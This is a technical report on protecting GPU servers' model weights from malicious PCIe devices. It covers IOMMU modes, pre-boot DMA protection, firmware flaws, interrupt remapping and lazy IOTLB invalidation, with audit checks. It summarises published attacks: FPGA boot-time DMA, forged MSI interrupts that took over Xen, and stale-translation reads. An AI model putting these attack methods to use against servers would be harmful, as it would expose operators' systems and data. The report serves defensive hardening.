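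Large groups weaken translation, because a network card can read any page that the kernel has made readable for a drive in the same group. The administrator can find them by listing each group's members. Group size depends largely on ACS, which NVIDIA's software turns off on DGX servers. However, NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Testing* tells Grace Blackwell owners to remove the package that turns ACS off.

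VFIO, the Linux framework that hands devices to virtual machines or ordinary programs, normally requires an IOMMU. Its no-IOMMU mode lets people run a device driver as an ordinary program on a machine without one, but the program can then make the device access any physical address. According to the Linux kernel documentation for the change that added this mode, there is no safe way to give a user full access to a DMA-capable device without an IOMMU.

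The developers made the mode hard to enable by accident. According to their description, which Red Hat reproduces in a bug report, the kernel must include a build option, the administrator must set the `enable_unsafe_noiommu_mode` parameter, and the program needs a special privilege. Using the mode also marks the kernel as tainted, so support staff can see that it is no longer in a supported state. The mode is easy to spot because its device file names begin with `noiommu-`. It is still being actively developed. Pan (2026), in *[PATCH v9 6/6] Documentation*, describes its extension to VFIO's newer device interface.

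For tuning virtualised servers with serious performance problems, Intel suggests turning the IOMMU off or enabling no-IOMMU mode. On a server that holds model weights, either change removes the IOMMU's protection completely. Switching to passthrough mode would avoid much of the same overhead while still confining assigned devices.

### How virtual machines change the picture

When a host assigns a network card to a virtual machine, VFIO gives the card its own translation tables, even if the host's default is passthrough. These tables map all of that guest's memory and none of the other guests' memory.

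With `iommu=pt`, the host's own devices can reach all of its memory. Suppose a host with 2 TB of memory runs eight guests with 240 GB each, assigns a GPU and a network card to every guest, and keeps one DPU for storage. Each assigned card can reach only its guest's 240 GB, but the DPU can reach the full 2 TB, including the model weights of all eight customers. Intel's statement that virtual machines keep the benefits of VT-d in passthrough mode is true only for attacks from devices assigned to other guests. A cloud provider that wants to protect its customers from its own storage and management devices has to use translated mode on the host.

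A customer usually can't see the host's settings, and boot parameters inside a guest don't affect them. To restrict a card's access to memory within its own guest, the guest needs a virtual IOMMU, which the hypervisor provides and the guest's kernel controls. The guest's tables limit which of its pages the card can reach, while the host's tables still block the card from memory outside the guest. NVIDIA's list of patches for Grace includes support for these nested tables from Linux 6.13 onwards. If the customer's kernel shows no IOMMU group for the assigned card, the guest has no virtual IOMMU for that card, and adding `iommu.passthrough=0` inside the guest will have no effect.

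## Protecting memory before the operating system starts

The Linux settings that restrict DMA take effect only after the kernel has loaded and started its IOMMU driver. According to Microsoft's *Kernel DMA Protection*, the Windows protection also works only after the operating system has loaded, and the firmware is responsible for protecting memory until then. Host memory usually contains no model weights this early, so an attacker would target code instead. A device that alters the kernel while it loads can take control of the server and read the weights later.

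Current servers use UEFI firmware, which follows a standard for starting a computer and handing control to the operating system. The table shows what can limit DMA at each stage.

| Stage | What happens | What limits DMA |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | The CPU runs its first firmware code | Main memory doesn't work yet |
| Memory initialisation | The firmware makes main memory usable | Protected memory ranges, if the firmware sets them |
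| Firmware drivers | The firmware scans the PCIe devices and starts the ones it needs | The IOMMU, if the firmware turns translation on |
| Loader | A small program reads the kernel from a drive or the network | The firmware's IOMMU settings, if any |
| Hand-off | The loader takes control of the hardware from the firmware | Often nothing |
| Early kernel | The kernel builds its own IOMMU tables | Often nothing |
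| Running system | The kernel has turned translation on | The kernel's IOMMU tables |

Older servers probably have no protection until the operating system turns on the IOMMU. *A Tour Beyond BIOS* (Yao, Zimmer and Zeng, 2017), an Intel guide for firmware developers, states that most UEFI firmware described the IOMMU to the operating system but didn't turn it on to protect itself. The first computers with firmware that could do so reached customers in 2019, according to Eclypsium's *Direct Memory Access Attacks* (2020).

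### Why a change made during startup can last

At reset, a PCIe device has no bus number, so it can't send valid requests. It receives the number when the firmware scans the bus, long before the kernel loads.

Servers have other defences for this period, but they check code only when it loads. Secure Boot blocks programs that lack a valid signature. Measured boot records a hash of each program in the TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a security chip whose entries software can't erase until the next restart. If a device changes a program in memory after these checks, the program has already passed the signature check and the recorded hash is still that of the original. The altered program can then change the next program it loads, which may include the code that sets up the IOMMU.

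Eclypsium attacked an HP ProBook 640 G4 laptop during startup with VT-d enabled. The researchers replaced its wireless card with an FPGA attack card, changed memory and ran their own code. The attack worked even though a separate chip had verified the firmware before the CPU ran its first instruction. Eclypsium says servers are equally exposed, though it tested only laptops in this study.

The attacker doesn't have to open the server. Eclypsium describes how malware on a running machine could use a flawed driver to install altered firmware on a network card, which would then attack memory at the next restart. Reinstalling the operating system wouldn't remove the altered firmware, just as it wouldn't fix an altered management controller.

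### Altering the IOMMU's tables before they take effect

Morgan, Averlant and colleagues (2016), in *Bypassing DMA Remapping with DMA*, used the startup period to attack the IOMMU itself. They put an FPGA card in a Dell workstation running Linux 4.3.4. The workstation's firmware let the PCIe bridges forward requests from every device, so the card could write to memory long before the kernel loaded. Linux then set up Intel's IOMMU in three steps:

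1. It wrote the root table, context tables and page tables to ordinary memory.
2. It gave the IOMMU the address of the root table.
3. It turned translation on.

Until Linux turned on translation, the IOMMU checked no memory requests, so the card could change the IOMMU's tables. The card prepared a false context table that would let its requests through without translation, then repeatedly overwrote an entry in the root table so that it pointed to the false context table. When Linux turned on translation, the IOMMU used the altered entry and gave the card access to all memory. The researchers used that access to change the running kernel so that an ordinary program could gain administrator privileges.

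The attacker needed exact knowledge of the hardware and kernel to predict where Linux would put the tables. On the test machine, the location stayed the same between boots. In a data centre with hundreds of identical servers, an attacker could work out the location on one and use it on the rest. The attack is harder to hide on a network card that the server already uses. If Linux expects the card to use translated addresses, the card's driver will probably fail, which may alert the administrator.

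Morgan and colleagues recommended that firmware stop bridges from forwarding requests that nothing needs yet. They also suggested building the tables in memory that the hardware protects from DMA, which Linux didn't do at the time.

### What the firmware can do

Firmware can protect most of memory from DMA almost as soon as memory is initialised. Intel's IOMMUs have registers that block every device from two ranges of physical addresses. Yao and colleagues describe a driver that leaves a gap between the ranges for a buffer shared by all devices. Firmware Security's *Intel patch for UEFI pre-memory DMA protection in PEI* (2017) reports an Intel patch that starts this protection immediately after memory initialisation. However, the ranges are the same for every device, so one device can read or alter data another has put in the buffer.

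Later in startup, the firmware can replace these ranges with full translation. Each device can then access only the regions that the firmware reserves for it and the buffers that its firmware driver has requested. The driver releases each buffer after the transfer. Intel's test machine made 895 such changes to the translation tables while starting Windows. At one to two microseconds each, they would take less than two milliseconds in total.

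Compatibility is a bigger obstacle. Many cards carry a small driver that the firmware runs at startup, and the driver's transfers fail if it doesn't request buffers properly. A manufacturer can put such a card on an exception list, which gives the card access to all memory. Yao and colleagues advise against using the list on new machines. One developer blocked all DMA in coreboot, an open-source firmware, and reported in GitHub's *Configure early boot DMA protection with IOMMU* that USB devices and disks stopped working. The next stage of the firmware still had to be changed to request buffers.

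Firmware can also turn off bus mastering, the ability to start requests, at the root port above a device, where the device can't override the setting. This blocks requests from every device below the port, so the firmware must leave bus mastering on for the port that leads to the boot drive, or to the network card if the server boots over the network. Without an IOMMU, a compromised device below that port can still reach all memory.

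### The gap at hand-off

The loader takes over from the firmware by calling ExitBootServices. By default, Intel's sample firmware turns off IOMMU translation at this point, because the IOMMU would otherwise block devices under an older operating system that doesn't manage it. Garrett (2020) points out in *efi*, a Linux kernel patch, that a hostile device can then attack before Linux sets up the IOMMU again. This gap exists even if the firmware fully protected memory until the hand-off.

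An uncompromised network card can also corrupt memory during the gap. TianoCore's *Exit Boot Services Event*, from a guide for driver writers, warns that a card still receiving packets may write them over memory that now belongs to the operating system. Drivers must therefore stop the card's DMA at hand-off, but a card with malicious firmware can ignore the instruction.

Garrett's patch lets Linux turn off bus mastering on all PCI bridges just before hand-off and turn it back on after configuring the IOMMU. Administrators can enable this with the boot parameter `efi=disable_early_pci_dma`. In *Allow disabling PCI busmastering on bridges during boot*, an earlier version of the patch, Garrett warned that some poorly behaved hardware would fail, so administrators should test the option on one server of each model first.

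Microsoft's *Kernel DMA Protection (Memory Access Protection) for OEMs* requires a similar method on Windows computers. The firmware must return the IOMMU to its power-on state at hand-off. It must also turn off bus mastering at every root port whose devices don't need DMA before their Windows drivers start.

Firmware that protects the hand-off can set a flag in Intel's DMAR table. Lu Baolu explains in *iommu/vt-d*, another Linux patch, that the flag indicates that no device can bypass protection, for instance by overwriting the IOMMU's tables, before the operating system enables the IOMMU. If the flag is accurate, the attack by Morgan and colleagues can't work.

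Linux makes little use of the flag. It responds by forcing the IOMMU on only if the machine has devices marked as untrusted, as Westerberg explains in a posting of the same patch. If the IOMMU would otherwise have been off, all other devices still use physical addresses, according to the code in the Linux kernel mailing list's *iommu/vt-d*. GPU servers rarely have the external ports that Linux treats as untrusted, so the flag usually has no effect on them.

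### Firmware that wrongly reported protection

On 17 December 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US organisation that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, revealed that some motherboards set this flag without protecting memory. Its note VU#382314, *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025), names four board makers. CERT/CC had notified them in August. Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi found the problem at Riot Games, a video game company whose anti-cheat software tries to detect DMA cards.

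On an affected board, the owner could choose to enable the IOMMU during boot, and the firmware would set the flag. But the firmware did not build the page tables or turn translation on, according to the machine-readable version of the CERT Coordination Center's note. Until the operating system started its own protection, a malicious device could read and change any memory. Riot Games warns that cheats can use this time to insert code and hide it before the anti-cheat software loads.

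The Hacker News lists the affected platforms:

| Board maker | CVE | Chipsets |
|---|---|---|
| ASRock, ASRock Rack and ASRock Industrial | CVE-2025-14304 | Intel 500, 600, 700 and 800 series |
| ASUS | CVE-2025-11901 | Intel B460, B560, B660, B760, H410, H510, W480, W680, W790, Z490, Z590, Z690 and Z790 |
| GIGABYTE | CVE-2025-14302 | Intel B660, B760, B860, H610, H810, Q670, Q870, W790, W880, Z690, Z790 and Z890; AMD A620, A620A, B650, B840, B850, TRX50, X670, X870 and X870E |
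| MSI | CVE-2025-14303 | Intel 600 and 700 series |

Most of these are desktop chipsets, and none is for two-socket servers like the DGX B300. But W790 and TRX50 are for workstations that can hold several GPUs, and ASRock Rack makes server boards. Each flaw has a severity score of 7.0 out of 10, although GIGABYTE rates its own at 6.8. CERT/CC describes an attacker who is physically present, but a built-in network card with altered firmware could carry out the same attack.

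Supermicro, a large maker of GPU servers, told CERT/CC that its firmware "is not affected". CERT/CC records that answer for the ASUS and GIGABYTE flaws and lists Supermicro's status for the other two as unknown. The unknown statuses probably don't matter, since each CVE describes one maker's firmware. AMD also says it is unaffected, even though GIGABYTE's list of affected boards includes some for AMD processors. A mistake in GIGABYTE's own code would explain this. AMI, which supplies firmware to many manufacturers, says the problem is outside its code.

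The note lists every status as "unknown" for 14 of its 24 companies, including Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo, Fujitsu, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CERT/CC contacted all 14 in October 2025 but had received no statement from them. As of 23 November 2026, the note had not been updated since 22 December 2025, so owners of these companies' servers should ask the manufacturer directly.

The four board makers have released firmware updates. The Hacker News reported that GIGABYTE planned its TRX50 fix for early 2026, but GIGABYTE's statement to CERT/CC already listed TRX50 among the platforms with updates. On ASUS boards, the owner must both install the update and set "IOMMU DMA Protection" to "Enable with Full Protection".

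### Measured late launch

A measured late launch lets a server start trusted code without relying on everything the firmware did earlier. Intel's version is called TXT, and AMD's uses the SKINIT processor instruction. 3mdeb's *DEV and IOMMU* (2020) explains that SKINIT measures an initial block of code, records the result in a TPM register and jumps to that code. The hardware protects the block from DMA during the launch. The launched code can then set up DMA protection for the rest of memory and check the kernel before starting it. Microsoft's *Force firmware code to be measured and attested by Secure Launch* (2020) describes the Windows form, Secure Launch. Linux supports Intel's version through tboot, and requires the IOMMU to be on when tboot starts the kernel.

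If a device altered the loader or kernel before the launch, the measurement will differ from the expected value. The launch itself doesn't reject altered code, so someone has to compare the two values, preferably on another computer. Some firmware code also keeps running beneath the operating system in a processor mode called System Management Mode. A late launch doesn't remove that code, so a device that altered it earlier may still control the server.

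### What to set and how to check it

An administrator should look in the firmware menu for a setting called pre-boot DMA protection or something similar, which may be separate from the VT-d switch. The setting needs to cover internal slots. On a newer HP laptop, an EliteBook 840 G6, Eclypsium could still run its own code through the solid-state drive slot when the setting was "Thunderbolt only". After the researchers changed it to "Thunderbolt and PCIe expansion card", every attempted read failed.

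Administrators can use the TPM's event log to find servers whose DMA protection is off. Microsoft requires firmware to record "DMA Protection Disabled" whenever the IOMMU or Kernel DMA Protection is off or in a weaker state. Server firmware that doesn't follow Microsoft's rules may not record this. Firmware with the fault in VU#382314 presumably wouldn't either, since it reported that protection was on.

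A more reliable check is to repeat the attack-card test while the server waits in its firmware menu, once with early protection on and once with it off. A blocked scan shows that the firmware protects memory while its drivers are running, but the scan doesn't cover memory initialisation or the gap at hand-off.

Early protection is most useful on servers that keep IOMMU translation on after startup. In passthrough mode, a compromised network card that can't alter the kernel during startup can alter it once Linux is running.

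## Confining the interrupts that devices send

An IOMMU's page tables limit which memory a device can reach, but not which interrupts it can raise. An interrupt makes a CPU core pause its work and run a handler, a routine in the operating system's kernel. A network card, for example, raises an interrupt to report that a transfer has finished. Older devices signalled interrupts over dedicated wires, but PCIe devices usually send a message signalled interrupt (MSI) by writing a four-byte message to a special address.

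On Intel and AMD servers, the addresses for interrupt messages fill the megabyte that starts at 0xFEE00000. In the original message format, the address selects the CPU core, and the data contain the interrupt type and a vector, the number that selects the handler. Only the address and length distinguish such a message from an ordinary DMA write, so any device that can do DMA can raise an interrupt of its choosing. Intel specifies that the IOMMU doesn't use its page tables to translate these writes, even if the tables contain a mapping for the range.

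### How forged interrupts took over a hypervisor

Wojtczuk and Rutkowska (2011), in *Following the White Rabbit*, attacked Intel's VT-d from inside a virtual machine that controlled a physical network card, an ordinary Intel model with its original firmware. VT-d confined the card to that virtual machine's memory. The attack worked even if the hypervisor, Xen, stopped the virtual machine from changing the card's MSI settings, because many devices can split one transfer into pieces that go to different addresses. The researchers made the card write the last four bytes of an incoming packet to the interrupt range, then pinged another computer, whose reply contained the four bytes they wanted.

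The researchers found three kinds of interrupt that an attacker could usefully forge. One was the start-up message that firmware uses to wake the other CPU cores, which makes a core run code from an address in the first megabyte of memory. Intel's manual doesn't list this message among those a device can send, but the processor accepted it. An attacker would still have to get code into that part of memory. The core must also be reset before it receives the message, and a core running a hypervisor postpones that reset until the hypervisor shuts down. The researchers tested the attack with code that played a tune, and heard it just before the machine rebooted.

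Another forged interrupt used the vector for a system call, which is a program's request to the kernel. The CPU treats the interrupt as a request from the program running on that core, with that program's permissions. The last one imitated a CPU error that normally comes with an extra value in memory. Without that value, the error's handler misreads everything the CPU has saved, though on Xen this only caused a crash.

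The researchers turned the system-call version into a working attack on Xen 4.0.1. The virtual machine repeatedly made Xen copy data from the network card's slow memory, so that the forged interrupt would probably arrive during a copy. Handling the interrupt changed a register that Xen was using to track the copy's length. Xen then copied far too much, overwrote its own table of handlers and ran the attacker's code. The attack depended on how the compiler had arranged a few instructions, so it worked with the compiler in Fedora 13 but not, by default, with the one in Fedora 14.

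The IOMMU limits a card's forged data writes to memory the card is allowed to reach, which in this case was the attacker's own. A forged interrupt is more dangerous because it makes the CPU, which can reach everything on the machine, run privileged code at a time its developers didn't plan for. On a cloud server without protection against forged interrupts, a customer who controls one assigned card might reach the model weights of every other customer on the machine.

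Joseph Cihula, an Intel engineer quoted in Beulich (2011), saw control over interrupts as a defence against denial of service. He argued that an IOMMU can fully isolate the hypervisor without it, but the working attack contradicts this. Xen's *VT-d (PCI passthrough) MSI trap injection* (2011) warned that a guest could take control of the whole host, and that KVM and other hypervisors were vulnerable on the same hardware. Xen's developers proposed a software patch, but expected that a guest could still crash the server.

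### What interrupt remapping checks

A hypervisor can't block the interrupt address range, because legitimate interrupts use it too. Researchers at Invisible Things Lab made this point in the comments on *Following the White Rabbit* (2011), which announced their paper, and criticised PCIe for not giving interrupts a separate packet type. Interrupt remapping solves the problem by having the device send only an index into a table that the kernel controls. The table entry supplies the core, vector and type. Intel's table has up to 65,536 entries of 16 bytes each.

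Suppose the kernel reserves entries 64 to 67 for the network card at 17:00.0. It gives the card the address 0xFEE00818, which encodes the number 64. To raise its fourth interrupt, the card writes the number 3 to that address. The IOMMU then does the following:

1. It recognises the write as an interrupt and checks the address bit that indicates the format. If the message is in the original format and software has disabled that format, the IOMMU blocks it.
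2. It adds 3 to 64 to get the index, 67. If the index is beyond the end of the table, it blocks the message.
3. It reads entry 67 from the table or from a cache. If the entry isn't in use, it blocks the message.
4. It compares the message's requester ID, 0x1700, with the one in the entry. If they differ, it blocks the message.
5. It sends the CPU an interrupt with the core, vector and type from the entry.

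If the card has malicious firmware and writes 4 instead of 3, the index is 68, which may belong to a drive. In that case, the card's requester ID doesn't match the one in the entry, so the IOMMU blocks the message. The card can't send a start-up message or a system call either, because no entry should contain one. For the same reason, Wojtczuk and Rutkowska expected remapping to stop their attacks even from a card that forges its requester ID. Such a card could only raise the normal interrupts of the device it imitates.

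The first step is essential because a device that can still use the original format can choose everything about the interrupt itself. Intel's hardware always blocks that format in x2APIC mode, which large servers need to number all their cores. A reply to drag (2012) in *Safe device assignment with VFIO* therefore recommends x2APIC as well as interrupt remapping. Linux also disables the original format explicitly, so it doesn't depend on x2APIC to block it.

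AMD's IOMMU can give each device its own interrupt table. It uses the requester ID to find the device's table and the low bits of the message's data to find the entry in it, so a card can't select another device's entry. This depends on software setting up separate tables. Xen once used a single table for the host and all guests on AMD servers, which let one guest raise another's interrupts.

On Arm servers, the interrupt controller, rather than the SMMU, confines the interrupts that devices send. A device writes an event number to a register of the Interrupt Translation Service (ITS). The hardware adds a device number, which it normally derives from the requester ID, and the ITS uses the two numbers to look up the interrupt and the core that should receive it. The SMMU translates the write like any other, so the kernel must map the register for the device. Some smaller Arm systems have an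 older component, GICv2m, that doesn't check which device sent the interrupt.

### How a server loses the protection

When a server runs without interrupt remapping today, the hardware is rarely the reason. Intel's desktop and laptop processors gained the feature only in 2011, but some Xeon servers had it about two years earlier, and all current servers support it. Linux turns it off on a few Intel chipsets from around 2009 because of a hardware fault.

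An administrator can turn off interrupt remapping with the boot parameter `intremap=off`. On Intel servers, `intremap=nosid` keeps the remapping table but skips the requester ID check, so a device can use any entry. Neither setting is suitable for a server that assigns devices to customers.

Faulty or altered firmware tables can also leave interrupt remapping off. Wojtczuk and Rutkowska removed the main interrupt controller from Intel's DMAR table before Xen started. Xen logged that it wouldn't enable interrupt remapping, but started anyway, even though the administrator had set `iommu=required`. Intel's measured late launch also succeeded, and the researchers found no sign that it measured the table. Xen's developers responded with a patch that makes startup fail in this case. Linux has a similar weakness on AMD servers, where it disables interrupt remapping and continues if the firmware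 table omits the interrupt controller.

By default, VFIO does not assign a device if the server can't isolate its interrupts. The option `allow_unsafe_interrupts` overrides this restriction. On a correctly configured server the option has no effect, because it leaves interrupt remapping on. But if a firmware update or a new boot parameter later disables remapping, VFIO will keep assigning devices without this protection. An administrator who finds the option set should remove it and check that the virtual machines still start.

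Some newer Intel hardware is safer because, according to Intel's specification, its IOMMUs block every MSI until software enables interrupt remapping. If remapping is off on such a server, the devices stop working properly, which the administrator would notice.

Passthrough mode leaves interrupt remapping on, but the host's own devices can rewrite all of host memory, including the interrupt table. Remapping therefore protects such a host mainly from devices assigned to virtual machines.

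### How an auditor can check it

On Linux, the evidence is in the boot log, the kernel's settings and the list of active interrupts.

| Where to look | Sign of protection | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Boot log, Intel | "Enabled IRQ remapping in x2apic mode" | "You are vulnerable to irq-injection attacks" |
| Boot log, AMD | "Interrupt remapping enabled" | "Disabling interrupt remapping" |
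| Boot parameters | no `intremap` setting | `intremap=off` or `intremap=nosid` |
| `allow_unsafe_interrupts`, in the settings of `vfio_iommu_type1` and `iommufd` | N | Y |
| `/proc/interrupts`, Intel and AMD | device interrupts with names that start with `IR-` | names such as `PCI-MSI` without that prefix |

The last row is the most useful because it shows the state of each device's interrupts on the running server. On Arm, a name that starts with `ITS-` means that the ITS handles that interrupt. These signs cover only interrupts, so the auditor still has to check each IOMMU group's mode.

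On an Intel or AMD server, each IOMMU group's `reserved_regions` file lists the range at 0xFEE00000 as `msi`. This entry appears whether or not interrupt remapping is on, and it only stops the kernel from using those addresses for buffers.

When Intel's IOMMU blocks an interrupt, it can record the sender's requester ID and a reason code. Code 22h means that the table entry wasn't in use, which can happen when a driver releases an interrupt before its device has stopped sending. Code 25h means that the message was in the original format, and 26h means that the requester ID was wrong. Both are more suspicious than 22h. An occasional fault may come from a driver bug, but repeated faults with different indexes suggest that a device is searching the table. Older kernels print the codes in decimal, so 25h appears as 37.

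### What remapping doesn't stop

In *On the Feasibility of Software Attacks on Commodity Virtual Machine Monitors*, Pék, Lanzi and colleagues (2014) attacked Xen and KVM while DMA translation, interrupt remapping and x2APIC were all enabled. Their tool made an assigned network card send many variations of interrupt messages. The hardware blocked messages with the wrong length or a vector below 16, but it also reported a system error, which reached the host as a non-maskable interrupt. The CPU can't postpone this kind of interrupt, which normally signals failing hardware. Interrupt remapping didn't apply because the chipset raised the interrupt.

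A guest could therefore halt the host, or mislead its owner into replacing a healthy motherboard. The researchers also considered running code on the host this way, but the handler restores the registers that the 2011 attack relied on changing. The problem affects Intel machines that report system errors, as servers normally do. The host's owner could turn off those reports, which would also hide real faults, or use narrower patches that developers had to write for each new chipset. In 2019, Intel added a fault code for malformed messages to its specification, but a particular server may still raise the system error as well. Owners who rent out machines with assigned devices should ask the manufacturer about CVE-2013-3495.

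Pék and colleagues also changed two bits that the hardware should ignore under the specification, and this changed the reported fault. They found no way to exploit this, but it shows that a guest can partly control what the host's fault handler receives, so the handler has to treat its input as untrusted.

The requester ID check can't distinguish devices that share an ID, such as older PCI devices behind a bridge, so one can raise another's interrupts. In a related Xen flaw, CVE-2013-1952, the hypervisor didn't check the source of interrupts from bridge devices, so a virtual machine that owned such a device could inject interrupts into the system.

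The interrupt remapping table doesn't limit how often a device may use its own entries. If a core needs one microsecond to handle an interrupt, a card that sends it a million a second leaves that core no time for anything else. Such a flood can slow or stop a server, but it doesn't expose the model weights. Interrupt posting reduces the load for devices assigned to virtual machines. The IOMMU records the interrupt in memory and notifies the CPU, then sends no new notifications for further interrupts until software has dealt with the first.

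Linux disables an interrupt if drivers fail to recognise more than 99,900 of its last 100,000 occurrences, but if a working card sends a flood, its driver usually accepts the interrupts as legitimate. An administrator can identify the card from the counts in `/proc/interrupts` and detach its driver. Linux then clears the card's table entries, and the IOMMU blocks any further interrupts from the card.

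## Choosing when old mappings stop working: strict and lazy invalidation

Even with translation on, a device can keep access to a page for several milliseconds after the driver takes the page back, because the old translation may still be in the IOTLB. Strict mode removes the old translation immediately, but this can slow fast network cards considerably. Linux therefore defaults to lazy mode on Intel and AMD servers, which removes old translations in batches.

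### From mapping to reuse

Suppose a server sends a 4 KB page of log data through its network card, and the kernel then reuses the page for model weights arriving from a drive.

1. The driver maps the page, and the kernel adds an entry to the card's page tables that allows the card to read it.
2. The card reads the page. The IOMMU stores the translation in the IOTLB, along with the read permission.
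3. The driver unmaps the page, and the kernel removes the page-table entry. In strict mode, the kernel also tells the IOMMU to discard the cached translation and waits for it to finish. In lazy mode, the kernel adds the unmapped address to a queue and carries on.
4. The driver frees the page. The kernel may reuse it immediately, in this case for the drive, which writes weights into it.
5. In lazy mode, the card can still read the page at its old I/O virtual address (IOVA), because the IOMMU finds the translation in its cache and doesn't check the page tables.

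Linux doesn't reuse the old IOVA until it has cleared the cached translation, but it can reuse the physical page before then.

The cached translation keeps its original permissions. Once a buffer's memory is reused, the card can still read someone else's data there if the buffer was for outgoing packets, or overwrite it if the buffer was for incoming ones. In *True IOMMU Protection from DMA Attacks*, Markuze, Morrison and Tsafrir (2016) give the example of a card that alters a packet after the firewall has approved it.

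A compromised drive could do the same to model weights. If a program checks each block as soon as it arrives, the drive can change the block after the check. It is safer to load the whole file, wait a fraction of a second and then compute its hash. By then the drive's old translations should have expired, so the hash will reveal any change the drive made through them.

### How long Linux waits

In the current Linux kernel source, each CPU core has a queue of 256 entries for each IOMMU domain. The kernel clears all of the domain's cached translations when one core's queue fills or a 10-millisecond timer expires, whichever comes first. In 2016, according to Markuze and colleagues, all cores shared one list with a limit of 250. Separate queues are faster but let more old translations accumulate.

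The wait is shorter when the card is busy. Markuze and colleagues give a rate of 1.7 million incoming packets a second for a 40-gigabit card. At that rate, a core that unmapped one buffer per packet would fill its queue in about 0.15 milliseconds. A malicious card could slow its own traffic to get closer to the full 10 milliseconds, but an attack may not require that long. A bug in the researchers' prototype crashed Linux by overwriting buffers within 10 microseconds of unmapping.

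The queue's limit applies to the number of unmapped buffers, not their size, so a full queue covers about 1 MB with 4 KB buffers and about 500 MB with 2 MB buffers. But the card can use only translations still in the IOTLB. In *IOMMU Deferred Invalidation Vulnerability*, a 2024 Boston University study, Rajapaksha, Delshadtehrani and colleagues cite 32 entries for a real IOTLB, compared with 1,024 in the emulator they used. The table shows the most a card could read at each IOTLB size if every page were 4 KB and the kernel cleared the IOTLB every 10 milliseconds.

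| IOTLB entries | Memory exposed at one time | Most the card could read per second | Time to read 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 131 KB | 13 MB | 21 hours |
| 1,024 | 4.2 MB | 419 MB | 40 minutes |

A real attack would be much slower, because the table assumes that the kernel has refilled every exposed page with new weights. The card can't control what the kernel puts in a page, and a server usually loads a model within minutes. The figure of 32 comes from a 2010 paper, so current servers may have larger caches. Even so, lazy mode is more likely to leak fragments of a model than the whole model. It is a bigger danger to small secrets such as encryption keys, which fit in a single page, and to kernel data that a card could corrupt with one write.

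The kernel source also contains a much larger queue, with 32,768 entries and a one-second timer. Schnelle added it in *iommu/dma* for virtual machines where clearing the IOTLB is especially slow. Linux uses it for guests on IBM's s390 mainframes, so those numbers don't apply to an x86 or Arm GPU server. Lu (2021) points out in *Re*, a comment on the kernel's help text, that in lazy mode a device may also keep using old translations from its own cache.

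### The defaults on x86 and Arm

The Linux kernel's build settings select lazy mode by default on x86 and s390, and strict mode on other processors, including Arm. Murphy (2021), in *[PATCH] iommu*, explains that this difference is historical. The Intel and AMD drivers have used lazy mode since 2008, and a change "gets noticed by people asking where their I/O throughput has gone". Most Arm IOMMU drivers supported only strict mode. The x86 default therefore doesn't reflect a judgment that Intel and AMD servers are at less risk.

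The boot parameter `iommu.strict=1` selects strict mode, and `iommu.strict=0` selects lazy mode. Neither affects devices in passthrough mode, so `iommu.strict=1` has no effect on the host's own devices on a DGX B300 with NVIDIA's `iommu=pt` setting. A GB300 has an Arm processor and normally runs with translation on, so it should use strict mode unless the distribution or a boot parameter changes the default.

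The IOMMU group's type shows the mode actually in use. If the kernel can't set up lazy mode for a device, it falls back to strict and changes the type from `DMA-FQ` to `DMA`.

Strict mode doesn't help if a driver frees a page without unmapping it. The kernel now has a debugging option, `iommu.debug_pagealloc`, that checks for such pages whenever the kernel allocates or frees memory. It slows the server and may miss errors, so it is better suited to testing a new driver than to production.

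### Reading a drive's data through a network card

Rajapaksha and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to publish a working attack on lazy mode. They used QEMU, a program that emulates a computer's hardware, to create a machine with two processor cores, 1 GB of memory and an Intel IOMMU. It ran Linux 6.4 in lazy mode and had two devices, an Intel 82574L network card and a SATA drive. The card was malicious, but the drive, the IOMMU and the operating system worked normally.

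The researchers filled the drive with a recognisable marker value and ran ordinary network and disk benchmarks at the same time, so that the kernel often moved pages from one device to the other. They modified the emulated card to record the addresses of buffers it had legitimately read. After each normal transfer, the card tried to read one of those addresses again. If the kernel had since given the page to the drive and the IOTLB still held the old translation, the card received data from the drive.

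The marker appeared consistently in the card's results. Some of it came through old translations, and some came from pages that held buffers for both devices, which strict mode doesn't prevent. The researchers didn't test a physical device. A real IOTLB may be much smaller than the emulated one, so other traffic could push the old translation out sooner. But they note that a malicious card can keep a translation in the cache by using it regularly.

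They also proposed a change to the IOMMU that would block old translations with less overhead than strict mode. To discard a translation, the IOMMU must fetch a command from main memory and may have to clear up to three other caches that hold parts of the page tables. The new design adds one bit to each IOTLB entry and one register to the IOMMU. When a driver unmaps a buffer, the kernel writes the IOVA and the device's requester ID to the register. The IOMMU then marks the matching entry as unusable, and any later request that uses it fails. The kernel still clears the IOTLB in batches.

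The researchers added this design to the emulator and to Linux, then repeated the attack five times for each configuration.

| Mode | Network throughput in the emulator | Leak through old translations | Leak through shared pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 4.73 Gb/s | yes | yes |
| Strict | 3.51 Gb/s | no | yes |
| New design | 3.95 Gb/s | no | yes |
| New design with bounce buffers | 3.82 Gb/s | no | no |

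The new design was 12.7% faster than strict mode but 16% slower than lazy mode. With bounce buffers added to both, it was 10.2% faster than strict mode.

The gain on real hardware could be quite different. The researchers justify using an emulator by showing that the existing modes rank in roughly the same order on a physical server, but that is weak evidence for the speed of a register that no physical IOMMU has. Their kernel code also takes a lock for every write to the register. Markuze and colleagues found that waiting for a lock was the largest source of overhead in strict mode on 16 cores, so a server with many more cores might benefit less.

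### Copying data instead of unmapping it

An operating system can avoid the choice between strict and lazy mode by never unmapping the memory that a device uses. Markuze and colleagues gave each device a pool of permanently mapped "shadow" buffers. When a driver maps a buffer for sending, the kernel copies the data into a shadow buffer and gives the device that buffer's address. For incoming data, the kernel copies the shadow buffer's contents into the driver's buffer when the driver unmaps it. The device never has access to the original page, so it can't see anything else on that page, and the kernel has no old translation to discard.

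For small buffers, copying is faster than strict mode. Copying a 1,500-byte packet took 0.11 microseconds, while discarding a translation took 0.61. With copying, a 16-core server on a 40-gigabit network received data up to five times faster than in strict mode. Its throughput was 0% to 25% lower than with no IOMMU, depending on the test, and the shadow buffers used less than 256 MB of memory.

The method is less suitable for large transfers. When the server sent data in 64 KB buffers on one core, each copy took 4.65 microseconds and pushed other data out of the core's fastest cache, making the method 10% to 20% slower than the alternatives. For very large buffers, the researchers propose copying only the partly filled pages at each end and mapping the rest in strict mode. They didn't implement this, although loading weights into a GPU would depend on it.

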